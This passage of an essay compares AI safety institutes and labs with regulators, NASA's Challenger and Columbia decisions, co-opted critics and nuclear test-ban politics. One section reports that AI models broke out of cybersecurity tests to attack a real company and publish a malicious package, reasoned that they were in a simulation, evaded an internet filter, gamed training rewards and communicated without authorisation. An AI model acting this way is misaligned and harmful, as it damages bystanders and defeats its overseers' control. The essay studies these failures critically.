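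Officials have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, where she took charge of a team that promotes socially useful applications of Claude. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs warned that people might think the companies were buying access and influence, and told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office. Sunak said he would give the pay to charity and would not advise on British policy. People still join evaluators outside government too, as Joe Benton did when he moved to METR.

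No public evidence suggests that any of these people favoured a past or future employer. For those who came from labs, the limited evidence is mildly reassuring. DeHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. Earlier jobs in finance also explained very little of the Dutch supervisors' attachment to the industry.

The pay gap between the UK institute and OpenAI is much wider than the gap between patent examiners and attorneys. Examiners typically earn $75,000 to $104,000 after two years and might start at up to $160,000 as attorneys. The UK institute has advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, whereas OpenAI's average stock pay of about $1.5 million was nearly eight times the top of that range. A researcher could accept the institute's salary for a few years out of public spirit and still know roughly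 how much pay she was giving up.

Some of the institutes' work resembles patent examination. A tester checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon can stop after 20 attempts or continue for another week with better tools. If she stops, nobody learns what the extra week would have shown. She also decides whether an odd result is a real danger or a fault in the test, and how strongly to word a private report. Leniency in these decisions helps one identifiable company, whose engineers know her from their calls. Unlike a patent examiner, she can't approve or block the product, so her leniency is worth less, but a mild report from a government institute is still useful to a company about to launch a model.

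Looking for ways around a model's safeguards is more like litigation. If an evaluator finds a trick that makes the model answer questions it should refuse, the company can confirm that it works and other labs will admire her for it, so ambition should make her try harder. The same is true of building tests that other researchers can rerun, such as those that use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software.

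A published estimate of what a model can do is closest to a credit rating, because outsiders can repeat some of the tests once the company releases the model and embarrass a careless evaluator. They can't do this for a model that the company uses only internally, or for an earlier version that it has since changed. Choosing which models and dangers to examine resembles the SEC's choice of which cases to pursue, where a favour would be hardest to see.

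### Cooling-off periods

Sheila Bair, who ran the agency that insures American bank deposits, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. The existing American rule is far weaker. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, was barred for a year from appearing before it on behalf of his new law firm's clients, but could advise them behind the scenes. A CAISI tester could join a lab the week after she left and help it prepare for CAISI's tests. The one-year rule would stop her only from contacting CAISI to influence it, and only if she had earned enough for the rule to apply.

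Longer bans make recruitment harder, and regulators already struggle to keep people. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of people who began working for bank regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who began two decades later. The best-educated employees left soonest. An AI researcher may lose more than a bank examiner from a year away, because much of what she knows about current models will be out of date when she returns.

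Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model of the federal workforce to estimate these costs. Extending the American ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of staff by 0.13 per cent. The effects are small partly because officials can keep their pay below the threshold for the ban. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* compares this with making agencies twice as likely to catch and reprimand lenient officials, which would reduce leniency by 50 per cent and the supply of staff by 4.1 per cent. That is about three times the reduction in leniency for each recruit lost. The estimates come from ordinary federal agencies, so they may badly understate how many AI researchers would refuse a job that barred them from later joining the labs.

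A narrower ban would have fewer drawbacks. Kempf suggests barring analysts only from firms they have recently rated, and *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023) also argues for conditional restrictions over a complete ban. This works well when there are hundreds of possible employers. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and a specialist in biological risks at a small institute may test models from all of them within a year, so a ban on joining companies she has tested would exclude her from the whole industry. The institute could assign each tester to one or two companies, but testers would then be less able to compare companies.

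Cooling-off periods also protect secrets. In 2014 Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, joined Goldman Sachs and obtained confidential supervisory documents from a friend still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty. Goldman, which said it reported the breach as soon as it discovered it, fired Bansal and paid $50 million to settle with New York's state regulator. An AI tester may know about several labs' unreleased models, and a new employer would benefit from what she remembers even if she took no documents.

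For staff who hold such secrets, a short wait on full pay seems better than a long unpaid one. If 15 people left a 100-person institute for labs each year, paying each of them £120,000 for a year would cost £1.8 million. That is a lot for a small institute, but researchers would not have to bear the cost of a rule that protects the public.

The institutes could also check work after people leave. Since 2010, American law has required a rating agency to review an analyst's recent ratings of a company when she goes to work there, and to correct any that a conflict of interest affected. When a tester leaves for an AI company, an institute could have a second team rerun some of her work on that company's models and compare her conclusions with those she reached about its rivals. She would know about this review from her first day at the institute, and it would not stop her from taking the job.

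## How safety norms loosen by small steps

Rerunning a tester's work can show whether she favoured a future employer, but only if the standard she was supposed to apply hasn't changed. A lab's standards can slip, and its whole staff can get used to each new level without anyone bribing or threatening them. People come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

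### From Challenger to Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets were built in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. In the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all.

On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas ate 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints, but the shuttle came home safely. Engineers looked for a cause, adjusted the putty that shielded the rings, and found in tests that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. More erosion followed, but the repairs seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In 1985, after gas burned through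 a main ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it before every flight up to Challenger.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found a repeated cycle. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each time, reviewers compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original design, so few people noticed how far the standard had moved.

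A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without a disaster before Challenger's last flight. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

Freezing weather was forecast for the launch. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA by teleconference not to fly below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned about the rings in a memo less than a year earlier, as SmartBrief recounts. NASA's managers objected that gas had also got past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a ban on flying below 53°F softened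 into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

The engineers had mostly shown data from flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights with undamaged rings and found damage on all four of the coldest launches, but only three of the 20 warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol already had this evidence, but nobody combined it in time.

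Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had broken no rules and sincerely believed it was safe to fly, although many people had concluded that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives under pressure to keep to the schedule. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her description of what led to the decision as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Her account doesn't justify the decision, and Boisjoly's warning shows that some insiders could still see the danger.

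In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off on most flights, and staff had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan's chapter *System Effects* explains that the accident investigation board found the normalization of deviance in both disasters. Anomalies were so common on the shuttle that neither the eroded rings nor the loose foam stood out as a warning until after the accidents.

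A safety researcher could go through the same process even if she doesn't much like her colleagues or expect to get rich. It becomes capture if she moves towards what her employer wants because nothing has gone wrong so far, even though that proves little. Someone who joins later may not have to change her mind, because she learns the loosened standard as the normal one.

### Anthropic's policy, version by version

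AI companies publish their main safety rules, so outsiders can compare each version with earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required regular tests to show which level applied. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the company decides when to loosen its own rules.

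Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, an increase about thirty times as long as the delay. Anthropic said that the extra days had produced better tests and that it wanted to avoid rushing them. It also disclosed that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin described in the policy. It judged that these lapses all posed minimal risk.

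Of all the changes to the policy, this one looks most like the O-ring case. Anthropic failed to meet its standard, nothing bad happened, and it then loosened the standard. But the company disclosed the lapse publicly and gave a sensible reason for the change. Careful testing every six months may well be better than hurried testing every three.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time.

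Anthropic called the revision minor. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. He thought that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but the company chose the less demanding interpretation just before it had to comply.

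Not every revision weakened the rules. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also split its threshold for automating AI research into two levels and gave more detail on the safeguards each required.

### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed the promise to pause unilaterally. It also replaced the old link between capabilities and safeguards with recommendations for the whole industry and separate plans for Anthropic itself. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models, and outsiders review some of these reports. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Kaplan's argument about competitors was another reason for the changes.

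Karnofsky gave a more detailed defence in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old policy had done some good. Its public goal had led many teams under different managers to work together to stop people tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That goal was ambitious but achievable. The next levels seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves, which he thought it could not do in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years.

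He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. He thought that if Anthropic paused during such a long period of uncertainty, people would see it as crying wolf.

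He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models had not crossed the next thresholds, because crossing them could badly damage the company. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable decision, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This is unusually direct evidence from an insider that a company's interests bear on its safety judgments. It also means that a strict rule can bias the tests it depends on.

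Anthropic changed the rule before it ever had to pause. Two weeks before version 3.0, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research, which would have required a written case about the model's risks. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder, and more subjective than it would like.

The timing can support either side. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and he thought that if Anthropic waited until the last moment, other companies would conclude they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. A sceptic could answer that a promise to pause is only useful when it is inconvenient, and that Anthropic dropped this one as that moment approached. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, which is another reason for someone else to check his argument.

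Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then. In April it clarified that its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress referred to how fast AI capabilities improve, not to how productive researchers are. Doubling the pace of improvement is probably harder, because it also depends on computing power. Later that month, Anthropic strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outsiders who review its risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months. Zarkesh saw a longer drift, with the company growing steadily more comfortable pushing the frontier.

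### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

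OpenAI's leaders make such decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight from a committee of the board. They wrote the clause in advance, without citing any particular release that made it necessary. That is better than inventing an exception during a crisis, and the requirement to announce any change makes it harder to loosen safeguards unnoticed. But if three labs adopted the same clause and a fourth released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, all three could follow their rules and end up only slightly more careful than the fourth.

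Google DeepMind added a similar condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, saying that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. In March, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public but did not publish a safety document for it until about three weeks later, which fell short of what critics expected. Google did not use the new condition to justify the delay. It explained that the release was "experimental".

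That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. Nobody is known to have been harmed because the document was late. Google had put the release in a category where publishing the document later seemed acceptable, without revising any promise. That is closer to what happened at NASA than an open change to the rules would have been.

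### What the companies said about the 2026 incidents

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the worst incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data.

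In another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic judged the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as people intend).

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of colleagues in asking both companies for more information. Anthropic replied on 24 August that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a line it later walked back, according to thezvi. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient. He complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. He also pointed out that Anthropic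 began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own.

A week after its letter, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had apparently engaged in motivated reasoning, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic published a fuller assessment on 9 September. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model had kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

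The letter to Congress gave much the same explanation that Anthropic had given in July. Its writers may not have known what the researchers were finding, or they may have preferred the gentler version, and no public evidence shows which. Either way, lawmakers got a more reassuring account than the one Anthropic published a week later.

The assessment also contains a closer parallel with the O-rings, which NASA knew were eroding before it learned how much harm the erosion could cause. Anthropic had described milder forms of both alignment problems in the safety reports for earlier models, and had released those models. It now says the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences of these known problems could be.

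Staff dismissed or failed to escalate other warnings during routine work. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. It had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests were over. According to Casar's account of OpenAI's technical report, a team at the company noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but nobody escalated it. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that lawmakers cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier OpenAI tests. OpenAI responded to the July attack by publishing its technical report and quarantining the internal model at the centre of the incident.

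A clean record can reassure outsiders as well. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 acting against its developers' wishes was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, but nobody knew this in March, and Anthropic did not find out until August. METR's statement about public use was still true, but the undetected break-in shows that a clean record depends on how hard people look for incidents.

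### When the companies stopped

NASA waived its launch constraint every time, but the labs have repeatedly stopped work. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started gaming its rewards, including one meant to encourage honesty. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month, found problems with more than 10 per cent of them, and fixed those before using them again. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Anthropic made all these decisions before anyone discovered the break-ins, so public embarrassment can't explain them.

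After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It also suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks and kept some suspended after most training had resumed. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Amodei said no safety incident had caused the six-week training delay he announced in November. More than 100 employees were due to join the dozens already moved to work on alignment, security and monitoring. Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones, compared with Anthropic's own 14 days.

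OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

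OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reuters, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the best single piece of evidence against a simple decline in safety norms, because OpenAI could have called the behaviour normal for its models and released Astra anyway.

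Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and many of the pauses lasted only weeks. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. The pauses fit that prediction, because the companies mostly attributed them to particular incidents and weaknesses, not to a model crossing a published threshold. The pauses show that insiders can still stop work when they see a problem, but not that they would stop for a danger with no visible warning signs.

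### Telling drift from revision

A deliberate revision of a rule differs from drift in that someone can state the old rule, the new one and the reason for the change. By this test, version 3.0 of the RSP was a revision, since Karnofsky argued for it openly and took significant responsibility for it. The dismissed warnings at Anthropic look more like drift. But a deliberate revision can serve the interests of the people who make it, and several reasonable revisions can add up to a large retreat if everyone compares each version only with the previous one.

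A fixed threshold helps because people choose it before they know the result. Suppose a lab decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes at least 6 of 10 weapons-related tasks. If the model completes 7, the staff can't easily decide that 7 is fine. But they could choose safeguards that are easier to implement, or test the model less thoroughly so that it completes only 5. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic suggests that the people who run the test should not be the ones who would suffer from a bad result.

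Outside sign-off only works if the outsider sees more than a summary. NASA held many levels of review before each flight, and Astronomy notes that its staff had completed every required check. Outsiders can now criticise Anthropic's risk reports, but the company can weaken the policy itself without their agreement. Giving them a veto would make self-serving changes harder, though it could also keep a bad rule in force, a danger that worries Karnofsky.

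Public change logs make small steps visible. Without Anthropic's log, outsiders might never have learned about the three late days in 2024. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies of several minor updates, but its log lists none for version 3.0, perhaps because the company rewrote the whole document. A short table comparing every version's main promises with those of 2023 would make a gradual retreat easier to spot.

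A log of rules leaves out the exceptions people make to them. NASA's written constraint stayed the same while managers waived it flight after flight. A lab could publish how many safety warnings its monitors raised each quarter, how many its reviewers dismissed, and how many of the dismissed warnings later turned out to be right. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, but it has not published those numbers.

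## What happens to critics who are brought inside

AI companies hire people who think the companies' products might kill everyone, even though this causes a lot of arguments. They do so partly because some of these critics are excellent researchers. But employing a critic also reassures regulators and job applicants, and she usually takes complaints to her manager before going to a newspaper. Sociologists call it co-optation when an institution absorbs its critics in a way that makes them less of a threat.

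Co-optation, unlike capture, needn't change anyone's mind. A critic may keep every belief she arrived with and still be harmless because her team has no money and nobody has to take her advice.

### The farm lobby and the dams

Philip Selznick gave the classic account in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity, make fertilizer and develop one of the poorest regions in the United States. Private power companies wanted to stop it, and many local people distrusted a powerful federal agency. The TVA's leaders responded with a "grass roots" policy of working through the valley's existing institutions.

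Selznick found that this policy covered two different arrangements. In formal co-optation, an institution shares the appearance of authority, or the chores that come with it, but keeps the power. The TVA's programme set up county farmers' associations to help distribute fertilizer and run demonstration farms. The associations did useful work and made the programme look like local self-government, but officials kept most of the control. In informal co-optation, an institution gives real power to a group strong enough to hurt it, usually without announcing it. The TVA left much of its farm policy to the state agricultural colleges, which were close allies of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly served better-off farmers.

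The TVA had absorbed the farm lobby to protect its programme, and in return it got powerful supporters who defended it in Congress. But the colleges' allies inside the agency also changed that programme. The TVA came to oppose other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers and conserve soil in the valley, and it gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

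*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, stresses conflicts within the New Deal and ruthless domination, so co-optation may not fully explain what happened there. But *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, which used five years of performance data from 500 organizations, supports Selznick's more general point. It found that outside partners can push a public body towards serving its more advantaged clients.

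The farm colleges could change the TVA because it needed their supporters. A safety researcher who brings only expertise is in a weaker position, more like that of the county associations, unless she would be hard to replace.

### How often acceptance is empty

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged established interests between 1800 and 1945. He judged each group's success in two ways. The first was whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its supporters, for example by negotiating with it or giving its members official posts. The second was whether those supporters gained what the group wanted for them. Together, the two measures give four possible outcomes.

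| | Supporters gained | Supporters did not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Opponents did not accept it | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won gains for their supporters, compared with 6 of the 28 that did not win acceptance. Acceptance may not have caused the gains, since a strong group can force its opponents to concede both. But acceptance without gains was the rarest outcome, which counts against the assumption that an offer of acceptance is usually a trick. Groups that wanted to replace their opponents did badly. By the same logic, a critic who wants a lab to fund more safety research has better prospects than one who wants it to stop building frontier models.

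Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward were much more pessimistic. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they argued that poor people win concessions by causing disruption, through strikes, riots and mass defiance, and that building formal organizations tends to end the disruption. An organization needs money and recognition, which it can often get only from the elites it is fighting. Its leaders start going to meetings, and the elites lose interest in them once the disruption stops. Piven and Cloward had seen this happen in the National Welfare Rights Organization, which they helped launch and which turned increasingly to lobbying before it collapsed in the 1970s.

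Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler replied in 1984 that organization can also sustain disruption. Black churches and civic groups in Montgomery, Alabama, kept a bus boycott going for more than a year by raising money and running car pools. In Gamson's sample, the better-organized groups were more successful. But Jack Goldstone reanalysed the sample in 1980 and concluded that national crises explained the timing of success better than organization did.

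A movement can also lose its independence while its methods spread. In the late 1970s, American activists set up community mediation centres, where trained volunteers helped neighbours settle disputes, because they thought the courts were expensive, slow and out of touch. In *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen describe how the movement grew closer to the courts over the next 25 years. In outline, their model has four stages: the two sides begin working together, the courts take up the movement's language and techniques, the courts absorb its people and programmes, and the movement's purpose changes.

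Suppose a mediation centre gets 20 of its 200 cases a year from a local judge. Ten years later, 160 of the 200 come from the judge, as does most of the centre's funding. Its mediators may still be kind and skilful, but they would find it hard to tell the judge that a quick settlement isn't always fair. Each step towards relying on the court helped more people, so there was no obvious point at which to refuse.

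### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the wider partnership in response. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It hoped to influence OpenAI and, by working with a leading developer, to make research on AI risk more respectable.

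Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought that Open Philanthropy would give OpenAI more respectability than it got in return. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, yet he doubted that OpenAI needed the money. He argued that OpenAI gained the public support of a funder known for worrying about AI. He probably underestimated how much the money mattered, since OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in total donations as a nonprofit. But OpenAI could have benefited from both the money and the public support.

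On Gamson's first question, OpenAI clearly accepted its critics. After Elon Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors. That year it also published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It's much harder to say whether the critics got what they wanted, because outsiders can't tell what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published its planned review of the partnership.

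Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that same year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No critic inside an AI company had ever used so much formal power. Five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was chief executive again, and Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley were leaving the board.

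The crisis wasn't only about safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But OpenAI reported in March 2024 that WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, blamed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Whatever their reasons, the directors couldn't use their legal power without losing it. Selznick's farm colleges had less formal authority over the TVA, but they had more allies and kept their influence.

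### The Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who fired Altman. He later said he regretted it and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Four months before the firing, he and Jan Leike had begun leading the new Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to get AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend.

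OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, when public alarm about AI was high. That March, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Shapira made the obvious objection in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Critics who wanted a pause got a research programme instead, although the researchers had wanted the programme.

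To show that it was serious, OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. Quartz reported that a source had told Fortune the company never made clear whether this meant 20 per cent each year or 5 per cent each year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and its total doubled every year. If the team got 20 units a year, its share of the total would fall from 20 per cent in the first year to 2.5 per cent in the fourth. If it got 5 units a year, its share would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

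The team apparently didn't get even the smaller amount. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. If that is a share of a total that had already grown several times over, the team could have received the smaller amount, but Fortune's sources didn't think it had come close.

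Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. OODA Loop reports that Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they "finally reached a breaking point". Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI presented dissolving the team as a way to spread safety work more widely, and Goldman (2024) reports that the team's work was to become part of the company's broader research.

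Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers left over the following months, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic. This looks like co-optation without capture, because the researchers' complaints suggest that they were still worried but lacked resources.

OpenAI had certainly accepted the team, since it gave the team a name, a famous leader and a public mission. The team also got part of what it wanted. In December 2023 it published experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers. But the team didn't get the promised computing power or the four years. Gamson's categories fit imperfectly, because he studied outside challengers and Sutskever had helped to found the company. OpenAI made a generous promise at the height of public concern, and little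 of it was left a year later. That timing is closer to what Piven and Cloward would expect, though one case can't establish a pattern.

### Budget, veto and publication

An insider can test whether an institution is offering her real power by asking whether she controls a budget. A promise of computing power is worth much more if it specifies the amount for each year, covers what happens as the company grows, and lets the team use its share without asking anyone. The Superalignment team seems to have been promised a headline percentage but to have had to make requests that managers could refuse.

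A critic who joins an AI company should ask whether she can stop anything there, and whether she would still have her job afterwards. A safety team has a small but real veto if it can delay a launch for 30 days and only the board can overrule it, with its reasons recorded. OpenAI's directors had the power to remove the chief executive, but the company's staff and its main investor got the decision reversed within a week. Critics therefore need support from people the company depends on before they use a veto, which is a good reason to explain their concerns to colleagues early.

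Critics inside a company can win support more easily if they can publish their concerns. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that compared the company's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her that the paper had harmed OpenAI, according to The New York Times. When the board fired him a few weeks later, it gave almost no details, so employees had little reason to take its side. The right to publish does not always come with a say in decisions. METR's embedded evaluators can publish their conclusions about Anthropic without its approval, but they have no vote on whether it releases a model.

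## Weapons scientists and the nuclear test ban

For forty years, American presidents who wanted to ban nuclear tests had to take advice from the people who carried them out. The national laboratories at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and Livermore, California, designed the country's nuclear warheads, and a third, Sandia, engineered the non-nuclear parts. Scientists at these laboratories knew more than almost anyone else about whether the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban and whether American warheads would stay reliable under one, but their careers and budgets also depended on testing.

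Most of these scientists don't fit the strict definition of capture, because they hadn't joined the laboratories to check or change them. But they posed the same problem for outsiders as the staff of AI companies do now. The scientists' knowledge and interests both led them to favour more testing, and secrecy laws kept nearly everyone else from examining the evidence.

### Could the Soviet Union hide a test?

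President Eisenhower tended to support a ban, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, opposed moves towards one. According to Physics Today (1998), an influential minority of physicists around Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted to continue testing, while the president's science advisers, including Hans Bethe, recommended a ban.

Experts from East and West met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to discuss how to detect secret tests, as Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. They concluded that a network of about 180 stations could identify most underground explosions down to 5 kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT). But they had very little data on underground tests and relied heavily on a single test, Rainier.

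Further U.S. underground tests that October produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had predicted, which meant the proposed network would miss or misidentify more small explosions. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, presented the new data to senior officials, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts in Geneva, told the same meeting that the data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. Neither man worked for a weapons laboratory, and Fisk was correcting his own conference's conclusions.

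Teller had been partly right. In December 1958 Teller, by then director of Livermore, visited Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958) records Teller's complaint that the Geneva delegation had misjudged how easy it would be to detect underground tests. Teller said he had made this point in July.

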